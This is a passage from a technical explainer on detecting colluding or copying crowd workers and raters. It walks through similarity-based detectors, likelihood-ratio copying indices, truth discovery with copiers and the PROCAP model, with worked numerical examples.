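3. Flag every pair whose similarity is above 0.85, and join the flagged pairs into groups.
4. Recalculate each product's average, counting each group as one rater.

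If rater A's remainders on n products are A₁ to Aₙ, and rater B's are B₁ to Bₙ, their cosine similarity is:

(A₁B₁ + … + AₙBₙ) / (√(A₁² + … + Aₙ²) × √(B₁² + … + Bₙ²))

The top of the fraction is large when both raters are above average on the same products and below average on the same products. The bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1. Two raters whose opinions are unrelated score around 0.

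### Why the average has to come off first

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues print a short excerpt from their real data. In it, P1 and P2 worked alone, and P3, P4 and P5 belonged to one colluding group.

| Task | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| T2 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| T3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.4 |
| T4 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4.4 |
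| T5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

On these raw ratings, the three colluders have cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98 with one another. But P2, who is honest, scores 0.88 to 0.95 with all three, so a cut-off of 0.85 would put P2 in the group. P2 scores this high because ratings are always positive, which raises every similarity, and because nearly everyone liked the product T2, so agreeing about it is weak evidence of copying.

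Subtracting each task's average removes both effects:

| Pair | Raw ratings | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| P3 and P4 (both colluders) | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| P3 and P5 (both colluders) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| P4 and P5 (both colluders) | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| P2 and P3 (one honest) | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| P2 and P4 (one honest) | 0.88 | −0.64 |
| P2 and P5 (one honest) | 0.95 | 0.17 |

No pair reaches 0.85, so P2 is no longer a suspect, but neither is anyone else. Five tasks are too few for this method. Three of the five raters are also colluders, so the averages are largely their own ratings, and subtracting the averages removes much of what the three have in common. In the full dataset of 123 raters, a group of three has little influence on the average.

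### Counting a group as one rater

The ratings for T5 are 2, 3, 5, 5 and 5, which average 4.0. If the three copied fives count as one opinion, the average is 3.3, so the copying raised the average by 20%, although the group had no interest in the result.

FINDCOLLUDERS can't identify which member did the rating, so it replaces the group's ratings with a single average. The average is 5 for T5 and 4 for T3, where the three members gave 3, 3 and 6.

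This correction works only if the detector finds the whole group. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues give the example of five colluders who rate one product 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their ratings should count as a single rating of 3. If the detector splits them into two groups, the first two and the other three, they count as two ratings, 1.5 and 4, which average 2.75. This kind of mistake is a problem for a requester who wants correct averages, though it doesn't matter to one who only wants to ban colluders.

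Merging is also gentler than deleting. If the detector wrongly pairs two honest raters, each keeps half a vote.

### A dataset with confessions

Real collusion data is scarce because colluders rarely admit to it. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues obtained ratings of 20 products by 123 people from a large e-commerce company that asked to remain anonymous. The company had questioned suspected colluders after the ratings, and 36 admitted to colluding, in about six groups of 2 to 11 people. These confessions are good evidence of collusion, but other colluders may not have confessed, in which case the dataset counts them as honest.

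FINDCOLLUDERS classified 93.5% of the raters correctly. It caught 94.7% of the colluders (its recall), and 85.7% of the raters it flagged were colluders (its precision).

These rates don't match the 36 confessions. Catching 34 of 36 colluders would give a recall of 94.4%, and catching 35 would give 97.2%. All three published rates fit if there were 38 colluders and the method caught 36 of them and wrongly flagged six other raters. The paper doesn't explain the two extra colluders, but it suggests that some of the six false positives may have colluded without admitting it.

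These results probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues tried several methods and kept the one that did best on this dataset and on their simulated data, and they chose the 0.85 cut-off by experiment. The company also supplied ratings only from surveys with known collusion. The method wrongly flagged 6 of the 85 honest raters, or about 7%. At the same rates, it would flag about 28 colluders and 68 honest people in a pool of 1,000 raters with 30 colluders, so most of the flagged raters would be innocent.

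The correction of the averages is more impressive. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues compared each product's average rating with the average they would have calculated had they known every group of colluders. Correcting for the copies reduced the median error across the 20 products from 5.33% to 0.70%, and the largest error from 17.94% to 2.85%. Copying also makes opinion look more uniform than it is. The correction brought the spread of ratings about seven times closer to the truth, by a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

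### Simulated raters

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues also generated 5,100 artificial surveys, each with 60 raters and 20 tasks, and varied the share of colluders from 0% to 50%. In each colluding group, one member rated the tasks and the others submitted the same ratings with random noise added. When half the raters were colluding, precision was still 99% and recall 93%. At that level, copying distorted the average ratings by a median of 7.5% and a maximum of 27%, and the correction kept the maximum below 6%.

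More tasks made detection easier. With 25 or more tasks per worker, accuracy and precision reached 99%, and in 51 surveys with 1,000 raters and 1,000 tasks the method made no mistakes. Analyzing each of those large surveys took less than a minute on an ordinary computer of the time.

A further test, with two-thirds of the raters colluding, is harder to interpret. The paper reports an accuracy of 87.71% with "no false positives", but its reported precision of 84.34% is impossible without false positives. Both percentages are consistent with the method catching every colluder and wrongly flagging about seven of the 20 honest raters, so "no false positives" may be a mistake for "no false negatives".

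All these simulations assume that a rater's opinion of one product is unrelated to their opinion of the next. But a real person who dislikes one sweet drink will probably dislike another, and so will other people who dislike sugar. The simulated honest raters shared no such tastes, so we can't tell much from the simulations' near-perfect precision about how often the method would mistake two people with similar tastes for colluders.

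### Where similarity misleads

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues accept that very similar tastes can cause false positives, but argue that colluders agree about many very different products, which people with one shared taste would not. This is reasonable if the job is varied, but less so if all 20 products are shampoos. Rating habits can also cause false positives, because subtracting a product's average doesn't remove a rater's general generosity. Two people who each rate everything two points above the average have a similarity of 1, even if neither copied the other. Subtracting each rater's own average as well would remove this effect.

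*Few shared tasks* make coincidences common. If honest raters' remainders are unrelated and follow a bell curve, about one honest pair in 60 would have a similarity above 0.85 by luck with five shared tasks, about one in 2,000 with ten, and about one in two million with twenty. The 123 raters in the real dataset make 7,503 pairs, so five shared tasks would produce about 120 false alarms and twenty would almost certainly produce none. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the six false positives, unless those raters skipped many of the products. Shared tastes or missing confessions are more plausible.

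One remedy is to trust a similarity score less when it is based on few tasks. In *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017) do this for tasks where workers choose labels. They score each question two workers share as +1 if the workers agree and −1 if they differ, then multiply the average by a reliability factor that depends on the number of shared questions. Two workers who agree on the only question they share get a similarity of 0.13, while two who agree on all ten shared questions get 0.86.

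*Occasional copying* is easy to miss. If two raters copy on half the products and work independently on the rest, their similarity will be around 0.5, far below the cut-off, but the requester will still count one opinion twice for each copied product. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues had begun to study part-time colluders and found that the method still worked as long as the copying was systematic enough.

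*Added noise* lowers the similarity between two followers more than the similarity between a follower and the leader. Suppose the leader's ratings typically differ from the average by two points, and each follower adds noise of about one point. Each follower then has a similarity of about 0.89 with the leader, but two followers have only 0.80 with each other, because they added their noise separately. FINDCOLLUDERS flags the pairs that include the leader but misses the pairs of followers.

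Joining flagged pairs into a chain would still recover the group, since both followers link to the leader. But chains can also connect people who have little in common. If A and B have a similarity of 0.85, and so do B and C, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.45. A rater who actually works with two groups creates the same problem, because nobody can tell which group that rater belongs in. *Approach to Detect Non-Adversarial Overlapping Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (Kamhoua, Pissinou and colleagues, 2017) addresses this case.

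*Objective tasks* pose a more basic problem, because accurate workers agree without colluding. Two honest workers who are each right on 95% of two-choice questions will agree on about 90% of them. Two workers who are right 70% of the time and copy on half the questions will agree on only 79%, so the honest pair looks more suspicious. Subtracting the average doesn't help, since two workers who are always right have identical remainders and a similarity of 1. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues restrict their method to opinions for this reason. A detector for labels has to work out how much agreement the workers' accuracy would produce without collusion. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) does this with a statistical model.

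Preference comparisons fall between the two. They are judgements, but competent annotators should often agree that one answer is much better, so some of their agreement arises without collusion, as in labelling.

### Replacing the fixed cut-off

A cut-off of 0.85 suited one company's product ratings, but it would flag too many people on a job where honest workers' answers are more alike, and too few on a job where colluders' answers are noisier. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Clustering-Based Collusion Detection in Crowdsourcing*, therefore proposed ACCD, a detector that needs no preset cut-off. It uses clustering to group similar workers together, and it handles both labels and continuous ratings. Xu and colleagues report that it outperformed existing detectors on real and artificial data.

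Density-based clustering illustrates how a detector can adapt to the similarities typical of a job. It places similar workers near each other and looks for groups packed much more tightly than their surroundings. For example, on a job where most pairs have similarities between −0.3 and 0.4, four accounts might all have similarities of about 0.75 with one another. A fixed cut-off of 0.85 would miss them, but they form an obvious cluster. On another job, where every pair has a similarity of about 0.75, the same four accounts wouldn't stand out.

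An adaptive method still requires choices, such as how small a group to report, and a tight cluster may consist of honest people with the same taste. The choice of clustering method also matters. In *Comparing Clustering Methods in Group-level Test Collusion Detection*, Peng used two sets of real exam data to compare three methods for finding candidates who had seen some of the questions beforehand. Clustering candidates by a pairwise statistical test caught many of the cheats but had a high rate of false alarms. Spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into groups, also caught relatively many and had the lowest rate of false alarms.

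For labels, Yuan and colleagues calculate a separate cut-off for each pair of groups they might merge. The cut-off is the similarity they would expect between an honest worker and an attacker's account that answers at random, plus a small margin. The method also puts honest workers into groups, so it uses test questions to decide which groups to remove. In a simulation where one attacker controlled 60 of 100 accounts, precision was 0.84 and recall 0.83 when questions had only two options, and both rose with more options. The method is weak against groups that copy from a competent member, since they would pass the test questions.

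Another way to set a cut-off is to measure how similar honest people's answers are. In *A Data Mining Approach for Detecting Collusion in Unproctored Online Exams*, Langerbein, Massing and colleagues (2023) compared the similarities among students who took exams at home during the COVID-19 pandemic with those in a supervised exam, where students had much less opportunity to cooperate. They used the comparison as a rule of thumb for which cases were "outstandingly similar". A requester could do the same by having a few dozen trusted people label some of the same items in separate rooms. This costs money, but it shows how much agreement the task produces without collusion. Measuring this matters more as the pool grows, because even a tiny error rate per pair yields many false accusations across millions of pairs.

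A search for colluders can also start with groups instead of pairs. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) deals with academic reviewers who cooperate to manipulate which papers a conference accepts. Checking every possible group is impractical because the number of groups doubles with each added reviewer. The method therefore first clusters reviewers who share research interests or institutions, on the theory that people need something in common to organise. It then tests each cluster for unusual scoring and removes members who appear innocent from the most suspicious clusters. A labelling platform could try this with workers' profiles, but a rented account shows its owner's details, so people who share rented accounts may look unconnected.

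### Comparing written answers

Some workers write text as well as select answers. Nvidia's annotators, for example, had to justify each preference in a sentence or two. Text gives a detector more to compare than a score does, because people can word the same opinion in many ways.

Matching answers are stronger evidence when their wording is rare. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (Wang, Jui and Thorpe, 2025) examines passwords that 558 Mechanical Turk accounts had been asked to invent. Thirteen accounts gave the same password, which appears only about once among 5.6 billion leaked passwords. From such matches, the paper identifies 31 people who apparently ran 193 accounts between them. Only one of the 31 had given identical multiple-choice answers from every account, so a search for identical choices would have missed nearly all of them, although a measure that allows for small differences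 might have caught more.

For ordinary sentences, a detector needs a measure of partial similarity. The simplest is *edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The texts "grey moth on bark" and "gray moth on bark" differ by one replacement in 17 characters, so they are about 94% similar. *Applying Text Analysis for Detecting Academic Misconduct on a Statistics Exam* (Whitaker, 2025) used this measure as only one component of an investigation at a Canadian university. Edit distance works well on lightly edited copies but poorly when someone rearranges the sentence, because turning "grey moth on bark" into "on bark, a grey moth" takes many edits.

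Counting words avoids that problem. A method called TF-IDF turns each answer into a list of word counts and gives more weight to words that few other answers contain. A detector can then calculate the cosine similarity of two lists with the same formula that FINDCOLLUDERS uses, with words in place of products. Giving common words less weight serves the same purpose as subtracting the average rating. If the photograph shows a moth, two answers that contain "moth" aren't evidence of collusion, but the same misspelling of "antennae" in both is a reason to check them.

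Comparing every pair of answers is difficult on large jobs, since 10,000 written answers make about 50 million pairs. *Optimizing Cheating Detection in Online Exams with K-Shingling, MinHashing, and LSH* (2025) compares word counting with a method that avoids comparing every pair in detail. The method cuts each text into short overlapping pieces, called shingles, and condenses them into a signature. Texts that share many shingles tend to get similar signatures. The method then sorts the signatures into bins and compares in detail only the texts that land in the same bin.

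None of these measures can detect a thorough paraphrase. Language models can represent a text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and cosine similarity can compare those lists too. But honest answers to the same question usually have similar meanings, so comparing meaning raises their similarity scores as well as those of copied answers. Detection therefore again requires a comparison group to establish how much similarity is normal.

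Every text-based method is less reliable when answers are short, because workers can write similar answers by chance. In the seven surveys that *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examines, the average written answer was between 14 and 33 words long. Many labelling jobs collect no text. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, point out that detectors of machine-written answers often depend on text and so are unsuitable for multiple-choice labels.

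## Statistical models that separate copying from honest agreement

When a question has many possible wrong answers, a shared error is better evidence of copying than a shared correct answer, and a statistical model can calculate how much better. Two workers who both answer correctly may simply know the answer, but independent workers seldom make the same mistake.

Suppose every question has five options, and each worker is right 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four wrong options at random. Each wrong option then has a 5% chance of being picked. Two independent workers give the same wrong answer on 4 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1% of questions. If one worker copies every answer from the other, they give the same wrong answer whenever the source is wrong, which is 20% of the time.

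| The two answers | Independent workers | One copies the other | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same and right | 64% | 80% | 1.25 |
| Same and wrong | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Different | 35% | 0% | 0 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if one worker copied than if both worked alone. For a shared answer, it equals 1 divided by the chance that an independent worker would give that answer. If that chance is 0.8 for the correct answer and 0.05 for a particular error, the ratios are 1.25 and 20. It then takes more than 13 shared correct answers to match the evidence of one shared error.

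The zero in the last row means that a single disagreement would rule out the possibility that a worker copies everything. But real copiers may do some of the work themselves, and if one copies 80% of the answers, the three ratios become 1.2, 16.2 and 0.2.

Suppose two pairs of workers each agree on 18 of 20 questions, so a simple count of agreements would treat them alike. Ana and Ben's 18 shared answers are all correct. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.2¹⁸ × 0.2², or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence either way. Carla and Dev share 15 correct answers and three wrong ones, which gives 1.2¹⁵ × 16.2³ × 0.2², or about 2,600. If one pair in a thousand copies, the probability that Carla and Dev are copying is about 72%.

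Shared errors are weaker evidence of copying when a question has only two possible answers, because everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. For workers who are right 80% of the time, the ratio falls from 20 to 5.

### Exam-copying indices

Exam boards have used this reasoning for decades. Holland (1996) describes the K-index in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*. The American testing organisation ETS used this index to judge whether two candidates shared too many wrong answers. Counting only wrong answers misses copying from a candidate with a perfect score, because that candidate has no errors to share. Lewis and Thayer (1998) consider that case in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*.

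Other indices count every identical answer, right or wrong, and compare the total with the number expected from honest candidates. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2018), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, prove that no test based on this count catches more copiers, at the same rate of false alarms, than flagging pairs with too many matches. The proof assumes that the examiner knows how likely a match is on every question.

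This approach can still give more weight to shared errors. One common version treats the source's answers as fixed and calculates:

index = (M − Σπ) / √(Σπ(1 − π))

Here M is the number of matches, and π is the chance that the suspected copier would have given the source's answer to a question without copying. A match on a correct answer with π = 0.8 adds 0.2 to the numerator, while a match on a rare wrong answer with π = 0.05 adds 0.95.

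The result depends on how well the examiner estimates π. The ω index uses the candidate's skill and how likely people of that skill are to choose each option on each question, so the expected number of matches is higher when a wrong answer is tempting. Romero and colleagues simulated copying with data from twelve national school exams in Colombia. Among the indices that kept false alarms to the intended rate, a version of ω detected the most copiers. In Sunbul and Yormaz's *Effects of Test Level Discrimination and Difficulty on Answer-Copying Indices*, ω and a related index detected more copying on harder tests, as one would expect if harder tests produce more wrong answers to copy.

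A photograph in a labelling job may have answers from only five workers and no answer key, so a detector must work out the true labels while it looks for copying. An exam, by contrast, has an answer key, and thousands of people may answer every question.

### Copy detection without an answer key

Websites pose the same problem, because they copy facts from one another without attribution. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, address it with a loop:

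1. For every pair of sources, use the likelihood ratios to calculate the probability that one copies from the other.
2. Count the votes for each answer, giving less weight to probable copies.
3. Treat the answer with the most votes as true, and return to step 1.

The discount in step 2 depends on the probability of copying. Suppose three sources give the same answer, any two of them have a 40% chance of being linked, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. The first source counts as 1 vote, the next as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the last as 0.68², or 0.46, for a total of 2.14 votes instead of 3.

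The model should discount copies starting in the first round. Otherwise, a widely copied error wins the vote and the model treats it as true, so the workers who copied it appear to share only correct answers.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the loop with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Two sources copied a third, and a plain vote gets three of the five employers wrong. At first, the method also assigns a 0.87 probability of copying to two honest sources, because they agree on three employers. That probability falls to 0.18 once the discounted vote shows that all three shared answers are right. It stays high for the copiers, which share errors. The method then gets four employers right, and all five when it also estimates each source's accuracy.

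They also tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. Plain voting was right for 71% of the books. Weighting the stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. These results are good evidence that the method improves answers, but weaker evidence that it correctly identifies copiers, since nobody confirmed which bookstores had copied.

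Someone trying to corrupt particular answers can exploit the low ratio for shared correct answers. In a simulation with 25 other sources, even 1,000 sources that copied everything from one unreliable source couldn't change a single chosen answer. But four copiers could change one when they copied 80% of the answers from a source that was right about everything else. Changing five answers this way took more than 700 copiers.

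Jiang, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers*, adapted the method to crowd workers. They used data in which 120 people rated forum comments as "good", "bad" or "other", and simulated copying by replacing 30 people's answers with copies of other people's. Their method inferred the right label about 8% more often than majority vote and about 7% more often than a version that ignored copying. They report only label accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how many honest workers the method would accuse.

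Jiang and colleagues also point out that wrong answers aren't equally popular. Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, although it is Canberra. If 20% of workers get the question wrong, and 70% of those say "Sydney", an independent worker says "Sydney" 14% of the time. A shared "Sydney" has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.14, or about 7. If the remaining wrong responses are split evenly among three other answers, each has a 2% chance and a ratio of 50. Both Jiang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues offer a correction that uses the average chance that two wrong answers match. In this example, it would give every shared error a ratio of about 10, which is too high for "Sydney" and too low for the rest.

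### PROCAP and the copying probability

These methods use one setting for how much copiers copy, whichever pair they are examining. PROCAP, the model that Song and colleagues propose, estimates a separate *copying probability*, H, for each pair. This is the share of tasks on which the two workers' answers came from one source. On those tasks they always agree. On the rest, each answers according to their own confusion matrix, so they agree only as often as independent workers would:

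P(agree) = H + (1 − H) × P(agree if independent)

Take two workers who are each right 70% of the time on two-way questions. If they work independently, they are both right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. If they actually agree on 79%, then:

H = (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5

They probably copied on about half the tasks. But the estimate depends heavily on their accuracy, because accurate workers often agree without copying.

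It also depends on how many tasks they share. About one in five pairs of honest workers who are each 70% accurate would agree on at least 17 of 25 tasks by luck, which gives an H of 0.24 or more. A detector that flagged every pair with a positive H would flag many honest workers.

### Fitting the model

PROCAP looks for the values of H, the confusion matrices and the frequencies of the true labels that best explain the answers. For one pair of workers, the logarithm of the likelihood is:

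(number of agreements) × log P(agree) + Σ log[(1 − H) × P(these two labels if independent)]

The sum covers the tasks on which the two workers disagree. To calculate the last probability, the model multiplies the two workers' chances of giving their answers under each possible true label, then averages the products, weighted by how common each label is. PROCAP then adds up the totals for all pairs. Because it works with pairs, it can also represent a worker who copies from different people on different tasks, which it could not do if it divided the workers into fixed groups.

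The formula accounts for whether two workers agreed but not which label they gave. To use the label, the model would need an extra confusion matrix for every pair, describing their answers when they collude, and there would seldom be enough data to estimate it. Because the formula ignores the label, shared errors get no special weight. They affect H only indirectly, by lowering the workers' estimated accuracy and so the agreement expected by chance.

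To avoid false alarms, PROCAP subtracts a penalty from each pair's total:

λ × n × H / H₀

Here n is the number of tasks the pair shares, H₀ is a first estimate of H without any penalty, and λ controls the overall strength of the penalty. Dividing by H₀ penalizes weakly suspected pairs much more heavily, so a pair with a first estimate of 0.05 is penalized at ten times the rate of a pair with 0.5. This pushes most small values of H to exactly zero, and the model treats those pairs as independent. Statisticians call this kind of penalty an adaptive LASSO.

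The fitting proceeds as follows:

1. Start by assuming that every worker is 70% accurate, every H is 0.5, and all labels are equally common.
2. Estimate everything without the penalty, using a loop like the Dawid–Skene model's. At each turn, the new H is the pair's observed agreement rate multiplied by the estimated share of their agreements that came from copying. In the example above, that is 0.79 × 0.5/0.79, so H stays at 0.5.
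3. Use these first estimates to set the penalties.
4. Hold the confusion matrices and label frequencies fixed, and find the best H for each pair.
5. Hold every H fixed, and estimate the confusion matrices and label frequencies again. Pairs whose H is zero now contribute the labels they agreed on as well. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the numbers settle.
6. Try several values of λ, and choose between the results with a score that rewards a good fit but charges for every non-zero H. The stricter of the two scores that Song and colleagues test is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

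Song and colleagues prove that, as the number of tasks grows, the probability of identifying exactly the right pairs approaches 1. They assume that the model describes honest workers correctly and that the data contain enough information to determine the model's parameters.

### From copying probabilities to labels

Once PROCAP has an H for each pair, it calculates how well each possible true label explains that pair's answers. Suppose two workers with 70% accuracy both answer "butterfly". If they are independent, their agreement favours "butterfly" over "moth" by 0.49 to 0.09, or 5.4 to 1. If they copy on half the tasks, PROCAP averages each figure with 0.5, the probability of a coin toss, and gets 0.495 to 0.295, or only 1.7 to 1. When H is 1, their agreement has no effect on the label.

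Song and colleagues say this is equivalent to removing duplicate labels, but the formula removes only part of their weight. If two of five equally accurate workers always copy each other, each honest worker belongs to four informative pairs and each copier belongs to three, because the pair formed by the two copiers is excluded. Each copier therefore gets three-quarters of an honest worker's vote, so the two together get 1.5 votes when they should get one.

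### Simulated colluders

Song and colleagues simulated ten workers who, when working alone, were each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Three or five of them colluded, on either half or all of the tasks. The colluders' shared answers were right 70%, 50%, 30% or 0% of the time, and the number of tasks ranged from 25 to 1,000.

They also varied the *baseline*, the model of how people answer when they aren't colluding. The Uniform baseline gives all workers the same accuracy, while the Homogeneous baseline gives each worker their own accuracy. The General baseline, which they used only on real data, gives each worker a full confusion matrix, as in the standard Dawid–Skene model.

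PROCAP helped most when half the workers always submitted the same random guess. Majority vote and the models without collusion detection were then right about half the time, while PROCAP exceeded 80% accuracy once there were many tasks. When the shared answer was usually wrong, the other methods could fall below 50%, but PROCAP with the Homogeneous baseline could reach 80%.

A poor baseline could cancel these gains. When there were many tasks and three colluders always shared an answer that was usually wrong, PROCAP with the Uniform baseline did worse than methods that ignored collusion. The Uniform baseline assumes that colluders are as accurate as everyone else, which was false here, and more data can't correct that. The Homogeneous baseline handled this case well but needed more tasks, because it has more numbers to estimate.

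PROCAP failed with either baseline when five of the ten workers gave the wrong answer to every question. Two explanations then fit the answers about equally well: the five who always agree are always wrong, or they are always right and the other five are usually wrong. Because PROCAP starts by assuming workers are mostly right, it ends up with the second. A few test questions would expose the mistake.

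### Real labels

In four real datasets, the number of pairs PROCAP flagged depended heavily on the baseline. All the questions had two possible answers. Depending on the dataset, workers said which of two blue bird species a photograph showed, whether a photograph contained ducks, whether a tweet was positive, or whether a document was relevant to a topic. The table shows how many pairs PROCAP flagged under each baseline, using BIC.

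| Dataset | Pairs of workers | Average shared tasks | Flagged: Uniform | Flagged: Homogeneous | Flagged: General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue birds | 741 | 108 | 446 | 305 | 0 |
| Ducks | 1,310 | 143 | 967 | 1,300 | 301 |
| Tweets | 1,005 | 10 | 494 | 740 | 445 |
| Documents | 688 | 16 | 326 | 227 | 198 |

On the blue bird photographs, a requester would suspect 446 pairs of workers or none, depending on the baseline. The General baseline is much more believable, because the ordinary Dawid–Skene model was right on 88.0% of the photographs, compared with 75.9% for majority vote. Some workers probably mistook one species for the other more often than the reverse. A model that allows each worker only one accuracy can't represent that habit, so it counts the resulting agreement as copying.

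Nobody knows whether any workers in these datasets colluded, but it is hard to believe that 1,300 of 1,310 pairs did, so these counts are better evidence that the baselines fit poorly than that cheating was widespread.

PROCAP's effect on label accuracy was just as mixed. With the Uniform baseline, it raised accuracy on the ducks from 68.3% to 73.8%. With the General baseline, it made no difference on the blue birds and lowered accuracy on the documents from 72.3% to 64.5%, below the 74.2% that majority vote achieved. With the Homogeneous baseline, accuracy on the tweets fell from 67.0% to 56.4%. Pairs of workers had few documents or tweets in common, which makes H hard to estimate.

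When Song and colleagues gave the model the true proportion of duck photographs, PROCAP with the General baseline reached 91.3% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 61.3% without collusion detection. Accurate labeling and copying both increase agreement, and the true proportion probably helped the model distinguish them. But the same information lowered PROCAP's accuracy with the Homogeneous baseline from 57.5% to 41.3%.

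Song and colleagues tested PROCAP on KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' product ratings, where 36 people had confessed to colluding. They converted the 1-to-10 ratings into four labels and counted ratings within one point of each other as the same. With the more flexible baselines, the true groups stood out clearly, along with some false alarms. Ignoring pairs with a low H removed most of the false alarms, but this again requires someone to choose a cut-off. The researchers don't report how many colluders they caught or how many honest people they flagged, so we can't say whether PROCAP beats the simpler cosine-similarity method on this data.

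### Removing repeated answers

Chen and colleagues take the more direct approach of removing repeated answers and measuring the effect. Their algorithm finds workers who submitted identical lists of answers, then infers the labels twice, once with every copy and once without the duplicates. Each time, it calculates how often each worker agrees with the inferred labels and the variance of these agreement rates across workers. If removing the duplicates changes the variance by more than 0.028, the algorithm treats the duplicates as collusion and leaves them out.

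In the paper's example, three of five workers submit the same ten answers. Those three agree with the majority 100% of the time and the other two 20% of the time, so the variance of the agreement rates is 0.154. When only one copy counts in the vote, the rates become 40% for the three and 80% for the other two, and the variance falls to 0.038. The change of 0.115 is well above the cut-off (the paper gives 0.176, apparently because of an arithmetic slip). Removing the duplicates raises the accuracy of the labels from 60% to 80%.

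By design, the method spares competent groups, because removing one of several identical correct lists hardly changes the result. This avoids penalizing experts who agree honestly, but it would also miss a competent person using five accounts.

Chen and colleagues added simulated colluders to what appears to be the same blue-bird dataset. When colluders made up half the workforce, majority vote was right on 32.4% of photographs, and removing the repeats raised this to 75.9%. When colluders made up 70%, removing the repeats no longer helped. It also did little on a dataset of website ratings in which each worker had completed only about 12 tasks, raising accuracy from 53.1% to 53.5% when half the workforce colluded.

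The original website ratings contained 21 groups of repeated answers, and the researchers suspected 11 of them because removing them improved accuracy. The improvement doesn't show that anyone copied, because honest workers who make the same mistakes also lower accuracy, and short lists of answers can easily match by chance.

PROCAP is better suited to part-time copying, since workers who copy on only half their tasks are unlikely to submit identical lists. Chen and colleagues' method is simpler and doesn't need to estimate a copying probability for every pair of workers. Song and colleagues criticised Chen and colleagues' measure as a rule of thumb but did not test the two methods against each other.

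### When hard tasks make honest workers look like copiers

PROCAP's most doubtful assumption is that a worker is equally likely to make a mistake on every task with the same true label. Suppose half the photographs are clear, and everyone is right about them 90% of the time. The other half are so blurred that everyone guesses. Each worker is right 70% of the time overall, so a model that ignores difficulty expects two honest workers to agree on 58% of photographs. They actually agree on 82% of the clear ones and 50% of the blurred ones, or 66% overall. The formula therefore gives an H of 0.19 for two workers who did not copy.

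The problem is worse when some photographs are misleading. If everyone labels the clear half correctly, but 60% of people mislabel each photograph in the other half, average accuracy is again 70%. Honest workers now agree on 76% of photographs, and H is 0.43, almost as high as for the pair who copied on half their tasks.

These figures are correct only if the model has estimated the workers' accuracy correctly. If every pair agrees unusually often, the model may instead overestimate everyone's accuracy. With the blurred photographs, an accuracy of 78% would explain the agreement without any copying. The honest workers would not be wrongly suspected of copying, but the requester would trust the labels too much.

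The obvious remedy is a baseline that includes difficulty, such as GLAD. Song and colleagues show how to use it but don't test it. In their version, the chance that a worker with skill α is right about a task with easiness β is:

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

In GLAD, any worker with positive skill has a more than 50% chance of answering correctly. The model can therefore describe the blurred photographs fairly well, but not the misleading ones, which most competent people get wrong. Its difficulty estimates would also be rough with only a few answers per photograph.

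A requester who already suspects a pair can check more directly by having trusted people independently label the items on which the pair shared an error. If 5% of these people make the same mistake, the likelihood ratio is 20, as in the five-option example. If 60% do, it is only 1.7. When such a misleading question has only two options, the other 40% answer correctly, so a shared correct answer is better evidence of copying than a shared error, with a ratio of 2.5. Collecting ten extra labels per item for a pair with three shared errors would mean buying 30 labels. The check would help less if both workers had pasted the question into the same language model, since trusted people might not make the model's mistakes.

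## Finding groups of accounts controlled by an attacker

Suppose ten accounts label photographs as "butterfly" or "moth". An attacker controls six and always submits the wrong answer from all six. The other four belong to honest workers who are each right 80% of the time. The attacker's accounts agree with one another on every photograph, each honest worker agrees with them on 20% of photographs, and any two honest workers agree on 68%.

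The requester would see the same rates if the six accounts belonged to experts who are always right and the other four workers were right only 20% of the time. More photographs wouldn't help. Reversing every true label and every worker's accuracy leaves the probability of every possible set of answers unchanged, so nothing in the answers favours one explanation over the other. (If butterflies make up 30% of the photographs in one explanation, they make up 70% in the other.)

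A detector that uses workers' answers therefore also needs some outside information. Its designer can assume that most workers are honest, which would be wrong here, or use one trusted worker or some photographs with known labels. In this extreme example, one photograph with a known label would be enough. The same ambiguity caused PROCAP to fail when five of ten simulated workers were always wrong.

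### The pattern that independent workers produce

Outside information is most useful once the requester has divided the accounts into groups, because it then has to settle only which group to believe. One way to find the groups is to look at how workers' answers correlate. Code "butterfly" as +1 and "moth" as −1, and multiply two workers' answers to the same photograph. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Its average depends on the chance *a* that one worker is right and the chance *b* that the other is:

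1. Write each answer as the true label times z, where z is +1 if the worker is right and −1 if the worker is wrong.
2. Multiply the two answers. The true label appears twice, and its square is always 1, so only z₁z₂ remains.
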